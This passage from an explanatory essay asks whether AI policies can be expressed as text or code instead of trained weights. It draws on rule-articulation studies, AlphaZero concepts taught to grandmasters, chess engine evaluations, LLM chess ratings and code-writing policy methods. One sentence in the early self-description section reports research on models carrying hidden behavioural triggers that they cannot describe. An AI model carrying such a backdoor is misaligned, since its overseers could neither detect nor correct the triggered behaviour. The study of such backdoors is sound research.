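GPT-3 labelled strings almost as well as GPT-4 but could hardly ever explain what it was doing. To make sure it followed the rules, Sherburn and colleagues trained it on labelled strings, including altered ones, until it was more than 90% accurate on both kinds for ten types of rule. They then asked it to state the rule in 200 cases, and it was never right. After further training on correct explanations of the other rules, its explanations were still 0% accurate on seven of the ten types, and more than 15% accurate on only one.

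GPT-3's failure to explain its policy clearly did not mean that the policy was hard to put into words. It may not even show that GPT-3 lacked access to its own rule. Training a model to write only True or False can make it worse at answering other kinds of question, and explanations of nine types of rule give it little variety from which to relearn that skill. GPT-4's success is also ambiguous, because the labelled strings were still in its context. It could have worked out the rule from them as a person would, without any insight into how it had produced its own labels.

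Later experiments removed the examples from the context, so a model's descriptions had to come from its weights. In 2024, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones, and the models could then name the city as Paris. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to prefer risky choices, using data that never mentioned risk as a trait, and it then described itself as inclined to take risks. But models that had learned to behave differently when a trigger appeared could not normally state what the trigger was.

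Models can describe some of what training has taught them, but a true description can still leave out much of the policy. For example, "I take risks" does not specify which bets to accept, so a second model with that sentence in its context would have to decide for itself.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The designers of ArticulateRules knew every rule in advance, but nobody had a list of what AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, had learned by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas that strong human players did not have, and tested whether those players could learn them.

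For every position, the network computes a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers represented a concept as a vector *v*, a second list of the same length, and measured how strongly the concept is present by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. They took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred, with activations *z⁺* at each step, and worse lines from the same search, with activations *z⁻*. They then looked for a vector that satisfied

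*v* · *z⁺ₜ* ≥ *v* · *z⁻ₜ* for every step *t*,

so that the concept is at least as strong throughout the good line as in the bad ones. For plans that aim to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Among the vectors that satisfied these conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which sets most entries to zero and keeps the concept simple.

Many such vectors are useless or already familiar, so two filters followed:

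- To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished program in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- To test whether a concept was new, they checked that activations from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce the vector more accurately than activations from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

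The pupils were four of the world's best players. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, which were sequences of moves, and then solved new puzzles that involved the same concepts. The players never saw a name or definition for any concept.

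| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later for a knight and a bishop, which are normally worth much less. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

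Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this puzzle as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description would fit many chess moves, and they admit that it may not capture the concept fully. They also argue that any description in existing words will make a new concept sound like an old one. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

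The study had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles for the same amount of time, so some of the improvement may come from learning to look for strange moves. No one received written definitions either, so the experiment cannot show that definitions would have failed. The results do suggest that experts can learn an idea from examples when its discoverers can barely describe it.

Chess positions and moves are easy to write down, so AlphaZero's examples could also go into a language model's context. They would count as a text policy if the model played better with them. It might not, since a grandmaster brings decades of practice to the examples, and the earlier version of AlphaZero learned from them by changing its weights.

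### Stating the right choice and making another

In the bandit experiment in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Google's Gemma2 27B often worked out the right button and then pressed another. When its calculation was correct, it pressed the button with the highest upper confidence bound score in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. These two choices differ only when an untried button has the highest score, so the model mostly worked out that it should press an untried button but pressed one it had already tried.

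One remedy, which required no change to the model, was a program that made it try every button once at the start. After that, the model nearly matched the upper confidence bound algorithm, so it evidently could choose well among buttons it had tried.

Training also helped. With reinforcement learning, the small Gemma2 2B tried a larger share of the buttons, up 12 percentage points, and a bonus for pressing an untried button raised the share further. The same model did about as well as the algorithm after learning to imitate 32,000 recorded runs of it. Its average tic-tac-toe result, where a win is 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, also rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random opponent and from −0.95 to 0 against a strong search program. The researchers measured the gap between stating and doing in the 27B model but trained the smaller ones, so these results are better evidence of improved play than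 of a closer match between words and actions.

Gemma2 dates from 2024, and later models may follow their own conclusions more reliably. But when a model has already written down the correct choice, a clearer instruction can add little. It would be simpler to have a program read the scores from the model's written reasoning and press the button.

### The saxophone lesson

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, made the best-known argument that written notes cannot replace practice. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines instead a teacher who gives each student one attempt, sends her away at the first mistake, and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having touched the instrument. Patel argues that nobody would learn to play this way, however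 many students failed and however good the notes became, and that users have no other way to teach a language model.

It fairly describes the Reflexion loop, in which each attempt begins with the same weights and a few more notes. Patel also drew on more than 100 hours of building tools for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten at tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and changing their instructions did not improve them in the way his human editors improved.

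But Patel's analogy assumes that every student is a beginner, who can't learn to play from notes alone. Notes on a difficult passage can be very useful to someone who already plays, and a language model has had a lot of practice at many tasks before it reads any instructions. Optimised instructions more than doubled Qwen3.5-4B's success rate on ALFWorld. Patel's argument applies best where the model lacks the underlying skill.

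Another of Patel's observations suggests that the form of the notes matters. When he wrote essays with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad. Its suggestions improved after he rewrote those paragraphs and showed it the new versions, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. He also found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would undo an optimisation after summarising its context because the summary had left out the reason for it. In both cases the model used the details while they were in its context and did worse once they were gone. The rewritten paragraphs were examples, like AlphaZero's puzzles, and an agent could keep them in full instead of a summary.

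Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that reinforcement learning could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. Greenblatt thought models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more experience to learn the same thing, but that both are differences of degree. Greenblatt also thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems. That would support Patel's view that notes have limits, but it would also make those limits much easier to address.

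### Can notes replace changes to the weights?

In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued more generally that the kind of learning that matters builds new concepts on top of earlier new ones, as AlphaZero does over millions of games and a person does over a 20-year career. In his view, no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert. He accepts that a frozen model might match what people can learn in a minute or so, but not what they learn in years.

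His central thought experiment concerns linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vectors. Suppose that developers train a language model on data from which they have removed linear algebra and everything derived from it. They then put several textbooks on the subject into its context. Could the model answer hard questions that the books do not answer, and develop the subject further? Byrnes predicts that it could not, for the following reasons:

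1. The concepts depend on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix stretches without turning, before understanding what a matrix does to a vector.
2. Each time the model produces a token, it must make sense of the textbook within a fixed number of layers, because its weights have not changed.
3. The chain of new concepts is longer than those layers can work through.
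4. Anything that the model writes is only more text to interpret, so its notes become an extension of the textbook and are just as hard to understand.

A human student would also write notes, but her brain would change as she studied. Byrnes argues that if she could send the finished notes back to herself on the first day, she would still need weeks of study to understand them.

Critics objected mainly to the last step. A model that writes can make more than one pass through its layers. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it could write an explanation that suits its early layers, so later passes would not have to repeat the work. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write such explanations and to look for a different one when it fails to understand.

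A transformer stores the activations of earlier tokens at every layer, and later tokens use them through attention. The stored activations for a good explanation of matrices could therefore affect the prediction of the next token much as updated weights would. On this view, the difference between learning in context and learning in the weights is less fundamental than it looks.

Stored activations have a limitation that weights do not. A layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so the early layers have access to shallow interpretations of the textbook, while deeper interpretations are available only near the top. To make a deep result available to the early layers, the model has to compress it into words. Both sides accepted this description but disagreed about whether words can carry enough information.

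The dispute is therefore about whether a policy can be expressed in text. One critic conceded that Byrnes would be right if no text could give the model a usable grasp of a new concept within one pass. The critic still found it plausible that a text that could do this would exist for some model in the near future, though slightly less so than earlier in the exchange. Byrnes accepts that a model can simulate any computer program in writing, but denies that this amounts to understanding. A model could multiply matrices by following the textbook's procedure one step at a time, but it might lack a sense of which of the many possible calculations is worth doing. In chess, a learned value function supplies this kind of judgement.

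### The mathematics of late 2026

Byrnes supported his prediction with observations about the models of the time. Developers were spending billions of dollars a year on training data, as one would expect if models depend on concepts from that data. People doing very original work reported that models fell back on familiar ideas. Models seemed most likely to fail in unusual private codebases with many interlocking parts. Mathematicians seemed to agree that models had not produced useful new ways to frame problems.

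The observation about mathematics soon needed revising. In October 2026, OpenAI released manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. In *VP ≠ VNP*, Lance Fortnow (2026) called it the year's most important result so far in computational complexity.

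Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model behind the October results received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Its weights presumably stayed fixed while it worked on each problem, so any new lemma or definition would have existed only in its text and stored activations, and the rest of the proof had to build on it. A model could hardly do this if its own new ideas were unintelligible to it on every pass.

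Still, these models had learned linear algebra and most other published mathematics in training, and a new proof may need only concepts close to known ones. After OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). They could evidently follow the main ideas without first learning a new field. The results therefore show that frozen models can go far beyond what they have read, but not how many layers of unfamiliar concepts a model can build in its context.

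### An experiment that would decide it

The closest existing experiment compares learning in context with learning in weights, using two unfamiliar languages. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Hope, a design from Google researchers in which some weights change as the model reads. The researchers gave a model material on Manchu and then on Kalamang, and tested its translations. With ordinary learning in context, the model lost much of its ability in Manchu after it was given Kalamang. With three groups of weights that updated at different speeds, it did nearly as well as when it learned one language alone. This suggests that updating weights can help a model retain knowledge it would lose when learning in context, but keeping two languages apart is different from building one concept on another.

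Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it, and it would be hard to run cleanly. Linear algebra appears throughout physics, statistics, computer graphics and a lot of code, and removing all of it would damage the model in other ways. Researchers could more easily invent a field of mathematics after the model's training ended, with definitions that build on one another to a known depth, and mark the answers with a proof checker.

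One copy of the model would have the textbook in its context and answer immediately. A second would have the same textbook but could write unlimited reasoning and notes. The researchers would train a third copy's weights on the textbook and practice problems, using as much computation as the second used for writing. They would then test all three on problems that the book does not solve, some requiring only the first definitions and others requiring all the later definitions that build on them. They would repeat the test on models with more and fewer layers.

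If Byrnes is right, the copy with notes will fail beyond a certain depth of concepts, however much it writes, and that limit will be higher in models with more layers. The copy with trained weights should get past it. If the copy with notes instead keeps solving deeper problems as it writes more, his critics are right that text can replace training, and the remaining question is how many more resources it takes.

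## Chess: hand-written evaluation against learned evaluation

Chess is well suited to comparing written and learned judgement because experts have described in detail how to assess a position, and programmers have turned those descriptions into code. The strongest programs have since replaced that code with trained networks. For about three years, one of them, Stockfish, could run with either the hand-written evaluation or a network, so its developers could measure how much weaker the hand-written one was.

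### Learning a value from the next value

One can fill in the value table for tic-tac-toe by working backwards from the finished games, but chess has far too many positions for that, so a program has to estimate values from experience. It could wait until a game ends and then move its estimate for every position in the game towards the result. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, analysed an alternative that Arthur Samuel had used in a draughts program in 1959. In temporal-difference learning, the program moves each estimate towards the one that follows it:

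*V(sₜ)* ← *V(sₜ)* + α × [*V(sₜ₊₁)* − *V(sₜ)*]

Here *sₜ* is the position after *t* moves, and the learning rate α is a small positive number that determines how much the estimate changes. All values are from the same player's point of view. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces *V(sₜ₊₁)*.

In Sutton's example, a board-game player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time and a win 10% of the time. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the position's value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. The player then reaches an unfamiliar position that leads to the bad one, but still wins. If the unfamiliar position starts with a value of 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the temporal-difference update changes its value to 0 + 0.1 × (−0.8 − 0) = −0.08. Learning from the result would raise it to 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0) = +0.1, even though the win was lucky.

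As in the tic-tac-toe table, a sharp fall in value shows where the mistake was made. But any error in the later estimate also carries over to the earlier one. Sutton describes a case where the method fails because the bad position always leads to a win when it is reached from the unfamiliar one. In that case, the game's result is a better guide to the unfamiliar position's value than the estimate for the bad position.

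A network uses the same weights to evaluate every position. An update adjusts those weights to bring one position's estimate closer to its target, which also changes the estimates for similar positions. This lets a program evaluate positions it has never seen.

### How AlphaZero trains

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how AlphaZero learned chess from nothing but the rules. Its network takes a position and returns a probability *pₐ* for each move *a* and a value *v*, the expected result on a scale from −1 to +1. The weights start at random, and training repeats the following loop:

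1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, it runs 800 simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches one for the network to evaluate. The simulations favour moves that the network considers likely, that have led to high values, and that they have seldom tried.
2. The program chooses its move according to π, the share of simulations that each move received.
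3. When the game ends, the program records the result *z* as +1, 0 or −1.
4. Gradient descent changes the weights θ to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ πₐ log *pₐ* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term brings the network's value for a position closer to the game's result. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, so a move that had a probability of 20% but received 60% of the simulations becomes more likely. The last term discourages large weights.

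The search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. Training teaches the network to make those choices without searching, so the next search starts from a better network. Unlike the one-step update above, AlphaZero's training moves each position's estimated value towards the game's final result. A single result can be misleading, but much of the luck should average out over AlphaZero's 44 million training games.

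After nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 100 games against the 2016 version of Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The match does not isolate the effect of learned evaluation, though, because the programs also searched differently and ran on different hardware.

### What is hard to put into words

The Stockfish that AlphaZero defeated judged positions by features that experts had named, such as material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and the possession of both bishops. Its evaluation was a weighted sum:

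*v(s)* = *w₁φ₁(s)* + *w₂φ₂(s)* + …

Each *φ* measures one feature of the position, and each *w* sets how much that feature counts. The developers chose the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Anyone who knows chess can read such a formula one term at a time.

In a sum of this kind, a feature counts for the same amount whatever else is on the board, unless someone adds a separate term for the combination. Stockfish's developers did this in part by giving pieces different values in the middlegame and the endgame. A network can make a feature's value depend on many others at once. For example, the queen sacrifice that grandmasters studied in AlphaZero's games worked only because a pawn near Black's king had advanced. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations may not matter, but a person writing the evaluation by hand would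 have to find the ones that do.

The judgement also has to be precise, since a player often chooses between moves of nearly equal value. Programs commonly express an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula converts an advantage of *x* centipawns into an estimated chance of winning:

100% / (1 + *e*^(−0.00368*x*))

An advantage of 20 centipawns gives 51.8% and one of 50 gives 54.6%, but a phrase such as "slightly better" covers both. Text can contain exact numbers, but then the reader has to measure every feature and add up the terms for each of about 30 legal moves without error. A program does this easily, whereas a language model would have to write out a lot of arithmetic before every move.

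Experts have written a good evaluation for chess, but Plaat reports that no scientist found successful heuristics for Go, and that programs had to learn from game records or self-play. This shows that a written evaluation for Go is hard to find, but it does not prove that none exists.

### Two evaluations in the same program

In August 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced that the program could use a small neural network instead of its hand-written evaluation. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", so called because the program recalculates only part of the network after a typical move. The network receives basic information such as where the pieces stand, with no measures of pawn structure or king safety. Developers trained it on the program's own evaluations of millions of positions, which came from moderately deep searches.

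Either evaluation could guide the same alpha-beta search, which looks ahead assuming each side will choose its best move and skips lines that cannot affect the decision. Comparing the two versions therefore comes close to testing the evaluation alone.

Developers measure such differences in Elo, a rating of playing strength in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, the network was at least 80 points stronger in tests in August 2020, even though it roughly halved the speed of the search. The gap grew as the networks improved. According to Stockfish's documentation, the written evaluation is about 250 points weaker, so a program using it would score about 19% against the same program with the network.

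Stockfish's developers deleted the written evaluation, which made up about a quarter of the code. They described it as "probably the best of its class" in an explanation reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. Removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by only about 2 points, because by then the engine used it only when a large difference in material had almost decided the game. The documentation dates the removal to August 2023, but Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) records a clean-up on 13 July that followed the removal. The first release without the written evaluation was Stockfish 16.1, in 2024.

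The gap of 250 points reflects how the program was developed as well as the limits of what people can express. The developers stopped improving the written evaluation after they introduced the network, and they tuned the rest of the program to suit the network. With more work, the written evaluation might have lost by less. But it was code with carefully tuned numbers, far more exact than ordinary chess advice, so a page of prose based on the same concepts would probably do worse.

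Named concepts are nevertheless enough for superhuman chess when a program can search millions of positions per second. Deep Blue used a similar written evaluation when it defeated the world champion in 1997, and Stockfish's was much stronger. Search makes up for many evaluation errors by looking ahead until the consequences of a move are clear. A player that cannot search as far depends more on evaluating each position correctly.

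The written evaluation also helped train the networks that replaced it. The early networks learned from values that an older version of Stockfish had calculated by combining human concepts with search. They could surpass the written formula because those values also reflected the results of the search.

### Playing well without looking ahead

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of this judgement a network could learn if it did no search. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion values. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these values. To play, a program runs the network on each legal move and chooses the one with the highest predicted value.

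The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the chess site Lichess. It could not have simply memorised the moves, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. It also solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.3% of the puzzles in that set started from a position in the training data.

The researchers also held a tournament between programs, with these ratings:

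| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million weights | 2,299 | not tested |
| AlphaZero, value network | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | not tested | 2,711 |

The transformer remained about 400 rating points behind the program it learned from. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained in the same way as AlphaZero, played better than the transformer when run without search. Both AlphaZero and Leela gained more than 400 points from search, so search still corrects a lot even when the learned evaluation is very good.

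The transformer's trouble finishing won games shows why precision matters. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, however many moves it took. In one won position, the smallest of the three transformers chose a mate in five over a mate in three. Its values also didn't commit it to the same plan on the next move, so it could switch between winning plans and sometimes draw or lose. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had Stockfish choose the move whenever the network rated all five of its best moves above 99%, so the rating of 2,895 includes some help from a program that searches.

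The researchers also divided the values into bins and trained the network to predict the right bin. A smaller network with 9 million weights agreed with Stockfish on 61.4% of moves with 16 bins and 63.4% with 128. Because the program averaged over the predicted probabilities of all the bins, it could still tell apart two moves in the same bin. The small difference therefore doesn't show that 16 grades of judgement are almost enough.

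A network can also play without using position values. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a newer Leela network that can choose strong moves from its move probabilities in a single pass. BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. Five games against one person are too few to measure its strength precisely, but they show again that training can build good chess judgement into a transformer's weights.

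### How well language models play

Language models are usually transformers as well, but they have to learn chess along with everything else. The ratings below are from ChessBenchLLM, a public list, as of mid-November 2026. Each row shows a model with a particular amount of written reasoning.

| Model and reasoning | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2,243 | 2,038 to 2,449 | 13 |
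| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, medium | 2,037 | 1,923 to 2,152 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1,996 | 1,895 to 2,096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1,867 | 1,637 to 2,098 | 11 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, none | 1,643 | 1,545 to 1,741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.1, high | 1,430 | 1,277 to 1,582 | 39 |
| GPT-5.1, none | 487 | 373 to 600 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 1,010 | 657 to 1,364 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, none | 175 | 26 to 324 | 30 |

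Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest rating, but that rating comes from only 13 games, so the model may not be stronger than the next few. Reasoning makes a much clearer difference. GPT-5.1 gained over 900 points from it and Claude Opus 4.5 gained over 800, each with its weights unchanged. More reasoning does not always help further. GPT-5.5 scored 103 with no reasoning, 523 at the low setting and 378 at the high setting.

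Some of the gain from reasoning comes from keeping track of the board. ChessBenchLLM gives a model the position, a diagram and the moves so far, and allows one retry after an illegal move. If the retry is also illegal, the model loses the game. Without reasoning, about 10% of Claude Opus 4.5's first attempts were illegal. If its retries were illegal equally often, it would forfeit about a third of 40-move games. Reasoning also lets a model look a few moves ahead, and the ratings do not separate the two benefits.

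The list tests models without written advice on how to play, so it does not measure what a text policy could add. A model may supply such advice itself. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 models refers to piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety, which are among the concepts in Stockfish's old evaluation. This does not prove that the concepts determined the moves, but the models evidently know them already, so a short text that only listed them would probably add little.

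Surprisingly, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, ranked above many later models that reason before moving, even though it does not. Its skill must be in its weights, presumably learned from game records in its training data. Later models without reasoning did far worse, so chess skill does not simply improve with general ability.

These ratings cannot be compared with the engines' ratings. ChessBenchLLM estimates ratings for slow games on Lichess by matching models against a few programs with known ratings there. Ruoss's rating of 2,895 comes from fast games against people, and the same network was rated only 2,299 against other programs on Lichess. The gap may arise because people resign lost games that the network would have failed to win, because programs punish its mistakes more severely, and because the two groups rarely play each other. The list's author also expects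 language models to do worse against people, who can find and exploit their weaknesses.

The November 2026 list does overturn an earlier finding. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players, and some lost to a player that moved at random. On the list, Maia-1100 has a fixed rating of 1,628, and 14 combinations of model and reasoning setting had rating intervals entirely above that. ChessArena's finding that almost all models played badly when they had to move without reasoning has held up better.

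### Training a language model on a value network's scores

A value network can also supply the reward for training a language model. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, to reason about chess puzzles and then choose a move. In one version, GRPO rewarded a model only for the correct move. In another, the reward was the chance of winning that Ruoss's 270-million-weight network predicted after the chosen move, so a good but imperfect move still received some reward.

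The network's scores generally worked better than the simple reward, from which two of the three models learned almost nothing. But all the models levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of the puzzles, while the network itself solved 95.4%. Hwang and colleagues compare this with 66.5% for models rated about 1,800. In Ruoss's results, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct got that score, so a language model had already done more than twice as well without reasoning.

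Hwang and colleagues suspected that their models lacked knowledge of chess rather than the ability to reason. To test this, they trained the two larger models on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3. The models then wrote fuller analyses but solved no more puzzles after reinforcement learning, and Llama solved fewer. No untrained model could correctly write out the position after one to five given moves, and the best model picked the better of two moves 53.7% of the time. The models learned nothing useful unless the prompt listed the legal moves.

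The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens abilities that a model already has, and cannot by itself supply missing knowledge of chess. This fits the evidence, but the training was also short. A model received about 154,000 scores over 150 steps, with 128 positions per step and eight attempts at each position. The network that produced those scores had learned from about 100,000 times as many. Each score also rated a move without identifying which features of the position made it good.

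ChessArena provides some support for the idea that knowledge was missing. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on conversations about chess, then on selected reasoning from games between models, and finally with reinforcement learning using rewards from Stockfish. When the prompt listed the legal moves, the model rose from near the bottom of their ranking to the best result of any model not trained to reason at length. It was a newer model with different training data, so the comparison does not show which of these differences mattered. Training the same model with and without the chess conversations, using the same rewards, would test Hwang's explanation more directly.

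## Policies written as programs

Stockfish's written evaluation was a program, so nobody had to apply it by hand. A language model can also write a policy as a program, which a computer runs so that the model doesn't have to carry it out itself. Code has an exact meaning, can hold as many precise numbers as the task needs, and can loop or search through thousands of cases.

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to play the video game *Pong* in two ways. When the model chose every paddle movement itself, as a ReAct agent, it lost by 17 points and took 1.29 seconds per move. When it wrote a program to play, it won by 18. An early version of the program steered the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. After reading a record of the game, the model changed the target to

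*ball's height + 5 × ball's change in height per time step*

and the score rose from −8 to +18. The program needed about 11 millionths of a second per move.

Writing a policy as code therefore largely removes one of the three questions about text policies, which is whether the model can carry out the text. An adequate program must still exist and run fast enough, and the agent must be able to find it.

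### PromptPO

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, tested whether writing programs could replace reinforcement learning. Their method, PromptPO, gives Gemini 3 Pro a description in Python of what the agent observes, which actions it can take and how the environment calculates the reward. The prompt does not explain how the environment responds to actions. The method then works as follows:

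1. The model writes a function that summarises an attempt in a few statistics, such as the highest and lowest values of quantities that affect the reward.
2. The model writes ten candidate policies, each a program that turns an observation into an action.
3. A computer runs all ten in the environment and selects the one with the highest average reward.
4. The model reads the results and writes a reflection of three or four sentences, comparing this program with the best ones from earlier rounds.
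5. The model writes ten new candidates, with the earlier winners and reflections in its context, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

If a program crashes, the model receives the error message and rewrites the program. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill also tried both five and twenty candidates per round. Five led to worse final policies, and twenty used more interactions with the environment.

PromptPO matched or beat the best reinforcement-learning method in 15 of 19 environments. It needed substantially fewer interactions in 14 of them, and less than a tenth as many in 11.

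| Environments | PromptPO against the best reinforcement-learning method |
|---|---|
| NoiseWorld, 5 random grids | Equal on all five, with far fewer interactions |
| Point Maze, steering a ball | Equal, with a seventh of the interactions |
| Meta-World, 4 robot-arm tasks | Equal on three, better on one |
| Simulated insulin dosing, pandemic rules and traffic | Better on insulin and traffic; equal on the pandemic, with less than a sixtieth of the interactions |
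| MuJoCo, 6 simulated bodies and machines | Worse on four; kept up on Reacher and Swimmer |

Every method failed on two of the 15, both of them grids, because none discovered that the agent had to visit two particular cells in the right order before going to the goal. When the researchers explained the requirement in the prompt, PromptPO wrote a program that met it.

The NoiseWorld grid contains types of cell that the prompt does not explain, such as walls and cells that may send the agent back to the start. Besides following rules, the programs estimated the outcomes of moves and then planned a route. Some used value iteration, which repeatedly updates each cell's value from the values of the cells the agent can reach next. A policy written as code can therefore calculate a value function while it runs, much as one fills in the value table for tic-tac-toe.

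### Joint torques and hand movements

In MuJoCo, an action sets the torque, or turning force, at each joint. In Meta-World, it specifies how far the robot's hand should move and how the gripper should close. PromptPO wrote the same type of program for both, a proportional controller, which acts in proportion to the distance from a target:

*movement = k × (target position − hand position)*

This formula describes much of what it takes to reach a button, because the simulator works out how the joints have to move. If the actions are torques instead, the right torque at one joint may depend on the angles and speeds of all the others and on which feet are touching the ground. So the choice of actions affects how long a policy has to be, as the reader's vocabulary does in tic-tac-toe. Redefining the actions can make a policy short enough to write, but then something else has to turn those actions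 into joint movements.

Torques probably don't fully explain PromptPO's losses. It kept up on Reacher, which also uses torques but only requires moving an arm to a target. It lost on tasks that require balance or a running gait, where the program also needs well-chosen numbers.

For Ahmed and colleagues' MuJoCo controllers, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote formulas for useful features, such as posture, speed and a repeating rhythm, and a separate random search fitted the weights that turn those features into torques. The resulting controller ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps on HalfCheetah, one of the tasks PromptPO lost. Some of the other scores are less impressive than they look because the environment also rewards staying upright. The Humanoid controller, for example, earned 473 points but finished slightly behind its starting point.

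Other programs plan as they move. In *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a controller for Ant, a simulated four-legged body. A rhythmic gait scored 2,291, and adjustments raised the score to 3,162. Codex then had the program test small changes to the gait in a copy of the simulator before each step. This raised the score above 6,000, which is typical of trained networks. Code can therefore control torques well, but this program needed an accurate simulator while it ran.

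In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the environment's source code. The programs it wrote as policies beat a standard reinforcement-learning method on 15 of the 16 tasks where it could try them out, but did less well on some tasks where it had to work from recordings. Higher scores in the table are better.

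| Tasks with recordings only | Best average among six learning methods | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D (steering a point) | 62.0 | 176.9 |
| AntMaze (walking through a maze) | 63.0 | 71.7 |
| Kitchen (a robot arm) | 54.4 | 90.2 |
| MuJoCo locomotion | 80.6 | 59.9 |
| Adroit (a robot hand) | 34.8 | 17.4 |

The last two rows suggest that precise movement remains difficult when the agent cannot test and adjust its numbers.

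### How fair is the comparison with reinforcement learning?

Gemini's training data probably included descriptions of most of PromptPO's environments. In one test, without internet access, it reproduced a maze that appears in the public documentation. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill therefore drew a new maze and created the random grids, which could not have been in the training data. Gemini's success there shows that it was not just reproducing memorized solutions. However, it could draw on value iteration, a method that took people a long time to develop.

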